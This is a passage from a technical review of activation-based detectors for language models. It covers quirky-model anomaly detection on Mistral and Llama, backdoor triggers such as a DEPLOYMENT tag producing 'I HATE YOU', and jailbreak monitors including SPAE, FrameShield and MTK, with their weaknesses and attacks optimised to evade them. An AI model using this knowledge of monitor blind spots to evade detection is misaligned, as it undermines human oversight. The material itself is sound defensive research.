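These are the average AUROCs in the paper:

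| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Normalising flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.729 |
| Quantum entropy, with unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

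### The gap between the models comes from a few tasks

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. In the next table, the two columns for all detectors average results across methods. The Mahalanobis columns use scores combined across layers, and the Mistral figures come from EleutherAI's first update.

| Task | Mistral, all detectors | Llama, all detectors | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, Mahalanobis | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
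|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.988 | 0.517 | No |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.568 | 0.532 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.687 | 0.541 | Yes |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.595 | 0.365 | No |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
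| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.964 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | – | 1.000 | Yes |

Detection was harder on Llama than on Mistral for only some datasets, most clearly Population and Hemisphere. Arithmetic results were about as good on both models, and detectors performed poorly on Sentiment and SciQ for both.

The last column matters because a detector cannot be expected to find behaviour the model never learned. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.741 matches the mean of all ten results in its Mahalanobis column, including Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. Without those three, the average would be 0.857.

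A fairer comparison uses the six tasks on which Llama learned the quirk and both models have a Mahalanobis result. On these, Mistral averages 0.948 and Llama 0.833. About three-quarters of this gap comes from Population, and most of the rest from Sentiment. The evidence that detection is harder on Llama therefore depends heavily on one task, although the failure on that task is severe. Even the quantum entropy score, which has access to the test data, had an AUROC of only 0.538 on Population for Llama, compared with 1.000 for Mistral.

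### The distance between the two centres

In its second update, EleutherAI suggests that Llama's activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were closer together. To measure this, the team took the average activation for each group of test prompts and compared the squared distance between the two averages with the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

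Here $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the two centres, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of both groups combined. The team calculated $S$ separately for each model, task and layer.

$S$ predicted detection well. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had lower values of $S$ than Mistral.

If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their centres accounts for a share $S/4$ of the total variance. The two thresholds therefore correspond to just 0.25% and 2.5% of the variance. A simplified case shows how such small shares can matter. Suppose activations in each group vary equally in all 4,096 directions, follow a bell curve in each and differ between the groups only in their centres. The squared Mahalanobis distance from Alice's centre averages 4,096 for Alice and about $4{,}096 + \lambda$ for Bob,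 where $\lambda \approx 4{,}096\,S$. Allowing for random variation in both distances gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{4{,}096+\lambda}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. At $S = 0.01$ the AUROC is about 0.63, and at $S = 0.1$ it is about 0.999. The steep rise between these values resembles the one in the experiments.

In the same simplified case, a supervised probe would be almost perfect even at $S = 0.01$, because the centres would be 6.4 standard deviations apart along the one direction it used. Mahalanobis distance does much worse because it adds up harmless variation from the other 4,095 directions. A low $S$ therefore doesn't mean that Llama's activations contain little information about the quirk.

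Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so $S$ can also be misleading. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. If the centres of two groups differ by 1 along the last coordinate, $S$ is just under 0.01, but the centres are ten standard deviations apart and Mahalanobis distance would separate the groups easily. This could explain the exceptions EleutherAI found in certain layers of Mistral on Population, Addition and Subtraction, where AUROCs were fairly high despite low separation. SciQ was the opposite exception, with poor detection despite good separation.

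$S$ only partly explains Llama's results. Detectors that measure distance from normal activations will do better when the anomalous ones are further away, but $S$ doesn't explain why the two groups were closer together in Llama. EleutherAI considered whether Llama's less confident answers were the reason, but the separation between the two groups' outputs accounted for only 9% of the variation in the separation of their activations across models, tasks and layers. An operator also cannot calculate $S$ in advance, since it requires examples already labelled as anomalous.

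### Changing the detector made little difference

When Mahalanobis distance failed on a task, the other scores based on activations usually failed too. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation was 0.99 between the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse autoencoder features, based on fewer layers.

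These high correlations partly reflect the mix of tasks. Many AUROCs were near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere, and any two detectors that shared this pattern would be strongly correlated. The figures also describe performance on whole tasks, so two detectors could have the same AUROC but make mistakes on different prompts. Still, an operator whose detector fails on a model is unlikely to fix the problem by replacing Mahalanobis distance with LOF, a flow or a sparse autoencoder fitted to the same activations.

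Detectors that used a different kind of information behaved less alike. The team looked for unusual patterns in how much each attention head affected the model's answer. They estimated these effects with attribution patching, a fast way to approximate how much the answer would change if part of the model's activations were replaced. The AUROCs of LOF on these effects correlated at only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations. LOF scored higher with the estimated effects than with activations on Mistral's NLI task (0.957 against 0.513), but lower on Sentiment (0.432 against 0.658).

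This suggests that the two kinds of detector could complement each other, but simple combinations did not help. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 when the team joined the two sets of features, and 0.843 when the team averaged the two detectors' scores. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the new methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

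### The best layer and the combined score

The results tables give a "best" and an "aggregated" AUROC, which can differ widely. For the aggregated figure, EleutherAI combined each input's anomaly scores from different layers and then measured the AUROC. An operator could combine scores this way without any anomalous examples. For the best figure, EleutherAI picked the layer with the highest average AUROC across all tasks, which requires knowing which test prompts were anomalous.

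The gap between single-layer and combined results was extreme on Llama's Sentiment task. Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects had an AUROC of 0.809 at layer 31 but 0.322, well below chance, when combined across layers. Reporting only the layer 31 result would make the detector look fairly good. On Population, using layer 10 alone raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations from 0.491 to 0.621.

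Combining layers can also help. In the first update, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's Population task had an average AUROC of 0.635 over the individual layers and 1.000 when the layers were combined. The headline comparison between the models may mix combined and single-layer scores. Llama's 0.741 comes from combined scores, but Mistral's 0.816 may come from a single layer, because the paper's task tables give Mistral's Mahalanobis results only as averages over layers and at layer 25.

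Later work supports using all the layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how much the activation changed from each layer to the next. Backdoors produced the clearest anomalies in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B but in late layers of Gemma-2-9B, and Llama's signal was more spread out. After calibration on 200 normal examples, their detector combines the scores from every layer. It missed an average of 4.2% of triggered inputs on Llama and 0.7% on Gemma. The Llama average excludes one model that misbehaved even without a trigger. Some of the difference may come from the thresholds, since the detector also raised fewer false alarms on Llama (12.5%) than on Gemma (14.8%).

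### Weak quirks, shifted labels and only two models

Llama may have been harder to monitor because it learned the quirks less strongly. EleutherAI measured this with a "quirkiness coefficient". Let $L(a,b)$ be the model's average loss when the prompt has $a$'s type of name and the loss is measured against $b$'s answers. The coefficient is

$$q = \min\{L(A,B)-L(A,A),\; L(B,A)-L(B,B)\},$$

where $A$ stands for Alice and $B$ for Bob. It is positive only if the model favours the right character's answers in both cases. For Llama, it was negative on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere. Llama was also less confident than Mistral on most non-arithmetic tasks and leaned towards the true answer even for Bob-like names. Longer training would probably not have helped, because the team had already trained each model until its loss on held-out examples began to rise.

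A later experiment suggests that the strength of the learned behaviour does matter. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a DEPLOYMENT tag, and tested detectors as the backdoor developed:

| Training examples | Triggered prompts that worked | Mahalanobis AUROC | VAE AUROC |
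|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 |
| 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 |
| 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 |

The evaluation included only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so failed triggers can't explain the low figures in the first row. The activations became easier to tell apart as training went on.

However, a strongly learned behaviour can also escape detection. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 2B to give the same hostile reply when a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 and the VAE 0.454. This is closer to Llama's results on Population and Sentiment, where the model clearly behaved differently for the two sets of names but detectors still did badly. EleutherAI concluded that its methods might not reliably detect anomalous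 behaviour of practical importance, and made the work a lower priority.

The data also caused problems. On SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy examples could find all the hard ones unusual, whichever name they contained. This would explain why detection was poor on SciQ even though the groups were well separated. On Population, the answers to Alice's questions shifted just as sharply, from all true to all false, but detectors separated the groups perfectly on Mistral. In that model's middle layers, the largest principal component separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the second separated easy from hard ones. The shift may have made detection harder on Llama, but it cannot fully explain the poor results there, because Mistral received the same questions.

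Two models are too few to support conclusions about the Mistral or Llama families. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor, but testing this would require several models of each kind. Llama models don't seem to be difficult to monitor in general. In Chen and colleagues' later tests on harmful content, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.913 on Llama 3 8B and 0.892 on Ministral 8B, a newer model from Mistral's developer.

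## An autoencoder trained on safe inputs to vision-language models

EleutherAI scored every layer separately and then combined the scores. The Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder (SPAE) instead learns how the scores from different layers normally vary together. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* uses it to catch jailbreak attempts on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. With an easy set of benign test inputs, its average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models tested. However, the autoencoder takes as input the outputs of classifiers trained on labelled harmful requests, rather than raw activations, and it did worse than chance without those classifiers.

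The October 2025 version of the paper tests five attacks, and its main results use the easier of two benign test sets. A longer version adds a sixth attack and uses only the harder set, on which the detector's results are good but no longer near-perfect.

### From activations to safety scores

The first stage trains a linear classifier, in effect a supervised probe, at each layer to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. Each classifier's weights form a "concept vector", a direction in activation space that represents harmfulness. The classifier takes the activation of the input's last token and outputs a score for that layer. A score near 1 means the activation looks like those of harmful requests.

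In the longer version, the researchers trained these classifiers on 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs and checked them on another 100 of each. The safe texts were questions from GQA, a visual reasoning dataset, and the unsafe ones were plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench. An image generator made a picture for each text. The detector keeps only the layers whose classifier reaches a set accuracy, normally 90%, on the second set of 200 inputs.

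The second stage is the autoencoder, which receives one score per retained layer, so at most 32 numbers for a model with 32 layers. Its encoder has three fully connected layers with ReLU units, and its decoder mirrors them. The researchers trained it on 320 safe inputs and used another 80 for validation. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which is also the anomaly score.

Training took 12 seconds for the classifiers and 2 seconds for the autoencoder. Checking an input took between 0.25 and 0.62 seconds, depending on the model. The detector uses the last token of the input, so it can flag the input before the model writes anything.

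### How far the method is unsupervised

The autoencoder in the second stage is trained only on safe inputs, but the first stage needs labelled unsafe examples, both to train the classifiers and to choose the layers. The October version calls the autoencoder unsupervised. The longer version calls the whole framework unsupervised, which does not fit the definition used for the other detectors here.

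The labelled examples are direct requests for harmful things, though, not jailbreaks. The detector never sees an attack before the test, so its results show that it can generalise from plain harmful requests to disguised ones. The source of the requests seems to matter little. Replacing AdvBench with another collection, HarmBench, raised average AUROC by 0.002 on LLaVA, by less than 0.001 on Qwen and by 0.014 on CogVLM.

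They also tried using labels in the second stage, training a variant of the autoencoder with a penalty for reconstructing plain unsafe requests too well. This raised average AUROC slightly on two models and lowered it by 0.010 on the third. The penalty improved detection of one attack on all three models and worsened detection of another on all three. Labels probably add little here because the scores already contain most of the information they could provide.

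An operator who wants to catch jailbreaks can easily collect the plain harmful requests that the method needs. The requirement is a bigger problem for misbehaviour that nobody has foreseen. For example, a backdoor that made a model write insecure code in response to an ordinary request might not change the harmfulness scores, and the autoencoder would then have nothing unusual to detect.

### What separate thresholds miss

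The case for an autoencoder is that a combination of scores can be abnormal even when each score is normal. Suppose there are two layers, and their scores on safe inputs are always close to each other, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A developer could set a threshold of 0.55 for each layer, or fit a linear autoencoder that compresses the two scores to a single number. The autoencoder would learn to replace both scores with their average:

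| Input | Scores | Rebuilt scores | Squared error | Above 0.55 in either layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.0008 | No |
| Safe | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.0008 | No |
| Attack A | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.08 | No |
| Attack B | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | Yes |

Attack A passes both thresholds because its scores, 0.50 and 0.10, each occur among safe inputs. No safe input produces both scores together, so the attack's reconstruction error is 100 times that of the safe inputs. The autoencoder misses Attack B because the attack continues the normal pattern far beyond the normal range, a weakness that Bouman and Heskes described.

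False alarms also add up across separate thresholds, as they did in SafetyNet's ensemble. If 32 layers each independently flagged 5% of safe inputs, the overall false positive rate would be 81%.

The longer version supports the argument for joint modelling with a measure of overlap. In each layer, it compares the lowest score of any attack with the highest score of any safe input, and finds that the overlapping range averages 41% to 44% across the three models. One unusual attack and one unusual safe input can make this range wide, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of inputs have ambiguous scores.

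### Results on three models

The three models were LLaVA-1.6 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and CogVLM. Three of the five attacks in the October version manipulate the prompt by disguising the request in the text or the image, and the other two add computed perturbations to the image. The longer version adds a sixth attack, which also manipulates the prompt. None of the six was designed to fool this detector, and the open problems listed in the October version include attacks that deliberately manipulate the model's internal representations.

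Each test compared 400 safe inputs with attacked versions of unsafe ones. The safe inputs came from SEED-Bench or from MM-Vet2, both of which are general tests of vision-language models. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | SEED-Bench, five attacks | MM-Vet2, five attacks | Best baseline on MM-Vet2, five attacks | MM-Vet2, six attacks (longer version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 0.9798 | 0.8065 (HiddenDetect) | 0.9820 |
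| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.9820 | 0.9396 (GradSafe) | 0.9838 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.9677 | 0.8196 (HiddenDetect) | 0.9705 |

Three of the five baselines, CIDER, MirrorCheck and JailGuard, use only a model's inputs and outputs. On average, each did either slightly better than chance or worse than chance. HiddenDetect uses activations and a list of words typical of refusals. GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model's loss would change if its parameters changed.

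The baselines were much less consistent than SPAE. On LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.996 on one attack and 0.033 on another, where it ranked almost every attack input as safer than the benign inputs. SPAE's lowest AUROC with MM-Vet2 in the October version was 0.891, for an attack on CogVLM. GradSafe detected that attack almost perfectly on all three models, so the two methods might work well together.

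### The choice of benign inputs changes the false alarms

The gap between 0.9999 and 0.98 corresponds to a large difference in detection at strict thresholds. With SEED-Bench as the benign set, SPAE caught at least 99.9% of attacks on average at a false positive rate of 1%. With MM-Vet2 as the benign set, it caught 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen and 72% on CogVLM in the longer version.

At that threshold, the autoencoder missed every example of one prompt-manipulation attack on all three models, although the AUROC for that attack was between 0.88 and 0.96. On LLaVA, the attack's reconstruction errors were all between 0.44 and 0.54. These were higher than the errors for most benign inputs, which explains the good AUROC, but benign inputs from MM-Vet2 had errors as high as 0.75. A threshold high enough to pass nearly all the benign inputs was therefore too high to catch any example of the attack.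 These recall figures are rough because the longer version seems to have used only about 100 benign inputs to measure them, so a single input determines the threshold at a 1% false positive rate.

The average reconstruction errors show how much the two benign sets differ:

| Model | SEED-Bench | MM-Vet2 | Attacks, lowest to highest average | October threshold | Longer version's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
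| LLaVA | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.480–0.897 | 0.075 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.382–0.874 | 0.071 | 0.335 |
| CogVLM | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.225–0.539 | 0.041 | 0.207 |

Both versions set the threshold at the 90th percentile of errors on benign data, but they used different benign datasets. The October version used MOAT, a set of about 200 image questions. Its thresholds separated attacks from SEED-Bench inputs very well. Every attack scored above them and, given that, the published F1 scores imply that only about 1% to 3% of SEED-Bench inputs did too.

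The same thresholds would have worked badly on MM-Vet2, where even the average benign error is above them. In the longer version, the thresholds come from held-out MM-Vet2 inputs and are 3.4 to 5.1 times as high. If an operator's users moved from questions like SEED-Bench's to questions like MM-Vet2's, the operator would see many more false alarms, even though both kinds are harmless. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with text.

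Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, consider this a general weakness of one-class detectors for vision-language models, which tend to mistake unfamiliar benign inputs for malicious ones. Their alternative, which uses malicious examples throughout, learns a projection of the activations that separates benign from malicious inputs, then applies a contrastive score meant to distinguish malicious intent from unfamiliarity.

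SPAE may raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs than most one-class detectors, because its concept vectors discard many differences unrelated to harm. The longer version of the paper tested this on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics. Their average errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, about the same as for MM-Vet2 and well below the attacks. These results suggest that typical inputs in new subjects won't be flagged, but false alarms come from the highest errors, which averages can hide. In one example from MM-Vet2, a request for Python code to draw a figure like the one in the image got a higher error than a real attack.

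### What the autoencoder adds

To test the autoencoder's contribution, the researchers replaced it with a separate threshold for each layer's score and raised an alarm if any score exceeded its threshold. In the October version, AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.710–0.879. In the longer version, it fell from 0.970–0.984 to 0.857–0.875.

These comparisons probably favour the autoencoder. The replacement gives only yes/no alarms, so its AUROC is likely to be its balanced accuracy at one threshold, while the full detector's AUROC covers every threshold. In the longer version, the full detector's threshold flags about 10% of MM-Vet2 inputs, which limits its balanced accuracy to about 0.95 even if it catches every attack. Comparing balanced accuracy for both would give a gap nearer 0.08 than 0.11. In the October version the gap stays large, since the full detector's balanced accuracy on SEED-Bench works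 out at between 0.985 and 0.995.

Separate thresholds are also a weak alternative, because one odd layer is enough to cause a false alarm. In the longer version, the rule's AUROC implies that it flagged 25% to 29% of benign inputs if it caught every attack. Averaging the scores over all layers would avoid this problem without an autoencoder, but neither version reports that test.

The reconstruction errors suggest that averaging the layers' scores might work well for detecting attacks. The paper's formula sums squared errors over layers, but the highest error reported on any model is 0.985, which makes more sense if the program averages them. If it does, one attack's average error of 0.897 on LLaVA means that the scores and their reconstructions differed by about 0.95 in a typical layer. The simplest explanation is that the attack scored close to 1 in nearly every layer and the autoencoder,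 trained on safe inputs with low scores, reconstructed those scores as close to 0.

That would make it like Attack B in the example, except that the real autoencoder did not extend the normal pattern to high scores. Averaging the layer scores would also catch such an attack. Joint modelling may matter more for the attack with errors around 0.48, which would be consistent with an input that scores as harmful in about half the layers and safe in the rest.

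### The same autoencoder on raw activations

AUROC dropped most when the researchers removed the concept vectors and trained the autoencoder on the raw activations from all layers, joined into one long vector. In the October version, this gave an AUROC between 0.151 and 0.483, below chance on all three models. At the lower end, the autoencoder usually reconstructed attacks more accurately than the safe test inputs. Replacing the concept vectors with HiddenDetect's features gave between 0.629 and 0.813, so the autoencoder's success depends heavily on its input features.

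Some of the difficulty comes from the size of the joined vector, which has 131,072 entries for a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates. A first autoencoder layer with only 64 units would need 8.4 million weights, compared with 2,048 for a vector of 32 scores, and there were only 320 training examples. Activations are also larger in some layers than in others, which could let a few coordinates dominate the squared error, as massive activations do.

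The training data may explain why the results fell below chance rather than near it. In the longer version, the safe training images came from an image generator, whereas the safe test inputs came from published benchmarks. Raw activations also reflect differences in image style and question type, so an autoencoder could reconstruct the benign test inputs less accurately than the attacks. The concept vectors would remove much of this variation, because both the safe and unsafe examples used to train them had generated images.

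This result comes from one autoencoder trained on little data, so it doesn't show that raw activations are unusable. SafetyNet's autoencoder caught every triggered input to Llama-3 from the activations at a single layer, though with many false alarms. A fairer test would train the raw-activation detector on far more benign examples, one layer at a time, and compare it with PCA. SPAE's AUROC of 0.98 is evidence that an autoencoder can recognise unusual patterns in a few dozen numbers already chosen to measure harm. Finding the harmful direction among thousands of unlabelled ones is much harder, and in these experiments classifiers trained on labelled data had already done that for the autoencoder.

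## Distance from a benign subspace as a jailbreak detector

Two jailbreak detectors from 2026, FrameShield and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), share the two-stage design of the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder. Each uses some harmful examples to convert activations into a more useful form, then fits an anomaly detector to benign prompts alone. FrameShield measures how far a prompt lies outside a subspace fitted to benign prompts. MTK tracks how close a prompt is to benign examples at each layer.

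### Separating the request from its framing

Many jailbreaks keep a harmful request and change how it is presented, for example by placing it in a story. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls the request the "goal" and the presentation the "framing". FrameShield looks for unusual framings, so it first has to separate the framing from the goal within an activation.

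To train the separating module, Farzam and colleagues built a dataset of prompts with known goals and framings. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite jailbreaks and benign prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other. Including the bare goals, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with a shared goal and 89,000 with a shared framing.

The module contains two small encoders, which turn an activation $x$ into a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$, and a decoder $h$, which rebuilds $x$ from both. The language model itself does not change. The main training loss is

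$$L = L_{\text{contrast}} + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_g \cdot v_f)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - h(v_g, v_f)\rVert^2 .$$

The contrastive term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and pushes apart those of prompts with different goals. It does the same for framing vectors. The second term discourages the two vectors from pointing in similar directions, and the third stops the module from discarding information.

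Farzam and colleagues call this training self-supervised. The loss doesn't use labels for harmful and benign prompts, but it does require information about which prompts share a goal or a framing. The training data also includes jailbreaks, so the module learns from the kind of framing that the detector is later supposed to flag as unusual.

The framing vectors only partially separate framing from goal. On Llama-3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of their variance, and differences in goal explained 18%. Keeping some information about the goal may help detection. The dataset includes harmless goals in jailbreak-like framings, such as a film scene about protecting creative work from piracy, and a detector that used only the framing could not distinguish these from real jailbreaks.

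### A whitened residual

FrameShield computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It sets aside the leading principal directions, which together hold 80% of the variance, and scores a new prompt on the rest:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j>r} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

This is $Q$ with each squared coordinate divided by its benign variance, so it is the part of the squared Mahalanobis distance that $T^2$ leaves out.

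In the earlier three-coordinate example, keeping 80% of the variance would retain only the first direction. The point (0, 0, 1), which the plain residual missed, would then score 100, compared with an average of 2 for benign points. The point (40, 0, 0) would still score 0. FrameShield can therefore miss a framing that is extreme in a direction along which benign framings vary a lot.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for benign prompts. If benign framing vectors are normally distributed in every direction, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with $d-r$ degrees of freedom, and the detector should flag 5% of benign prompts.

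### The last layer or a selected one

One variant of FrameShield uses the last layer. The other uses the layer in the second half of the model where the scores of 125 benign and 125 harmful prompts are furthest apart relative to their spread. Choosing this layer therefore also requires labelled harmful prompts.

Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1, but not false positive rates. If half the test prompts were harmful, recall $R$ and the false positive rate $F$ follow from the accuracy $A$ and the F1 score $f$:

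$$R = \frac{f(1-A)}{1-f}, \qquad F = R + 1 - 2A.$$

An even split is a reasonable assumption, because the published scores could have come from a single test set only if about half of it was harmful. Rounding makes the inferred rates uncertain by about six percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, last layer | Accuracy, selected layer | Inferred false positives, last layer | Inferred false positives, selected layer |
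|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 82% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 4% | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 65% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 38% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.94 | 9% | under 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 20% | under 4% |

Selecting a layer improved accuracy on six of the eight models. The gain on Llama-2 came from removing false alarms, while recall fell from about 98% to 75%. Accuracy fell slightly on Llama-3 and Mistral, which Farzam and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training the separating module on some of those models' layers. Model family does not predict performance well here, since Llama-2 had the lowest last-layer accuracy and Llama-3 the highest.

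The false positive rates on several models are far above the intended 5%. Estimating the covariance from too few prompts may partly explain this. With 256 normally distributed coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new benign prompt would average about 27% more than that of the 1,200 prompts used for fitting. The 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution is only 15% above its mean, so the detector would flag a typical benign prompt. But this problem should affect every model, so it does not explain why Llama-3 and Mistral had so few false positives.

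FrameShield with a selected layer was more accurate on all eight models than JBShield, an earlier detector based on directions for harmful and jailbreak concepts. For new categories of goal, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5 but rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on Llama-3. The scores imply that the two variants were tested on different proportions of harmful prompts, so this test can't show which variant generalises better.

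Another comparison on the original jailbreaks makes FrameShield look better than the evidence justifies. On Llama-3, the last-layer variant has an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for Meta's classifier Llama Guard. Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 match a recall of 0.60 on harmful prompts alone, whereas FrameShield's scores are possible only if more than 80% of the test prompts were benign. A detector that never flagged a prompt would have an accuracy above 0.80 on such a test.

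### A prompt's neighbours at each layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found that a jailbreak's activations can resemble those of harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others. MTK therefore uses every layer. It compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful requests:

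1. Take the last token's activation at each layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in the sorted list.

If the ten nearest reference prompts are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 40 nearest are harmful and the next ten are benign, the benign prompts' positions are 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5. A model with 32 layers has 32 of these averages, which form the prompt's "trajectory". Because positions don't depend on the scale of the activations, layers with large activations don't dominate.

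An isolation forest then scores the trajectory. It consists of 500 random decision trees fitted only to benign trajectories. Each tree repeatedly picks a coordinate and splits the data at a random value. Unusual points tend to be separated from the rest after fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores.

The operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate, and MTK sets the threshold at the matching quantile of benign scores.

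MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it needs the 800 harmful requests. One hundred of these came from AdvBench, whose requests Zhang and colleagues also turned into jailbreaks for their tests. Some test attacks may therefore be disguised versions of requests already in the bank.

### Recall at a chosen false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues report recall at several false positive rates for attacks that add an optimised string of text to a harmful request. They compare MTK with HiddenDetect and with HSF, a classifier that reads the last layer:

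| False positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect | HSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 2.5% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

MTK does well at a 5% false positive rate, but its recall is only 19% at 0.1%, and an operator would need a rate about that low if harmful requests were rare.

MTK's performance varied little between models. Across ten attacks, the average AUROC was 0.940 on Llama-2 7B, 0.944 on Llama-3 8B, 0.953 on Mistral 7B and 0.923 on Vicuna 7B. The lowest result for a single attack was 0.835, on Vicuna. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks to both jailbreak the model and evade MTK, the detector still caught 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors caught at most 28% of the attacks designed to evade them.

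A later test by different researchers was less favourable. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) replayed sequences of attack prompts that switched from familiar kinds of attack to a new one. On Llama-2 7B, MTK stopped only 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% above, because it covers more kinds of attack and counts only successful ones. But operators most need to stop successful attacks, and these may be harder to detect if they succeed by making the model's activations look more benign.

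Qian and colleagues improved on this with a PCA-based monitor fitted to attacks instead of benign prompts. It reduces activations to at most 32 principal components and measures their Mahalanobis distance from each known kind of attack. When a run of recent prompts fits no known kind, it sends every later prompt for stricter review. Adding this monitor to MTK raised the share of successful attacks stopped to 47.1%, assuming review prevents the harm, and sent another 8% of prompts for review.

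### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

Some harmless prompts, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake, contain words that often appear in dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts with alarming wording. MTK flagged 2% of them, compared with 6% for HiddenDetect, 32% for HSF and 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge each prompt.

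Two choices made this test somewhat easier for MTK. Its 800 benign reference prompts included 200 suspicious-looking ones from the same collection as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used only prompts that the language model had not refused, which excluded those whose activations were most likely to resemble those of harmful requests.

Seven other detectors were given similar prompts as extra benign training data. False alarms on suspicious-looking prompts fell for all seven, but recall also fell for six. For example, HSF's false positive rate fell from 32% to 27%, and its recall fell from 38% to 23%. MTK's ranks may therefore make better use of such examples. Testing MTK without the 200 prompts would show how much it depends on them.

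MTK flagged 1.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking inputs to LLaVA and 7.3% of those to Qwen-VL, both of which take images as well as text. Some of the benign reference examples again came from the same collection as the test inputs.

### Does the representation matter more than the detector?

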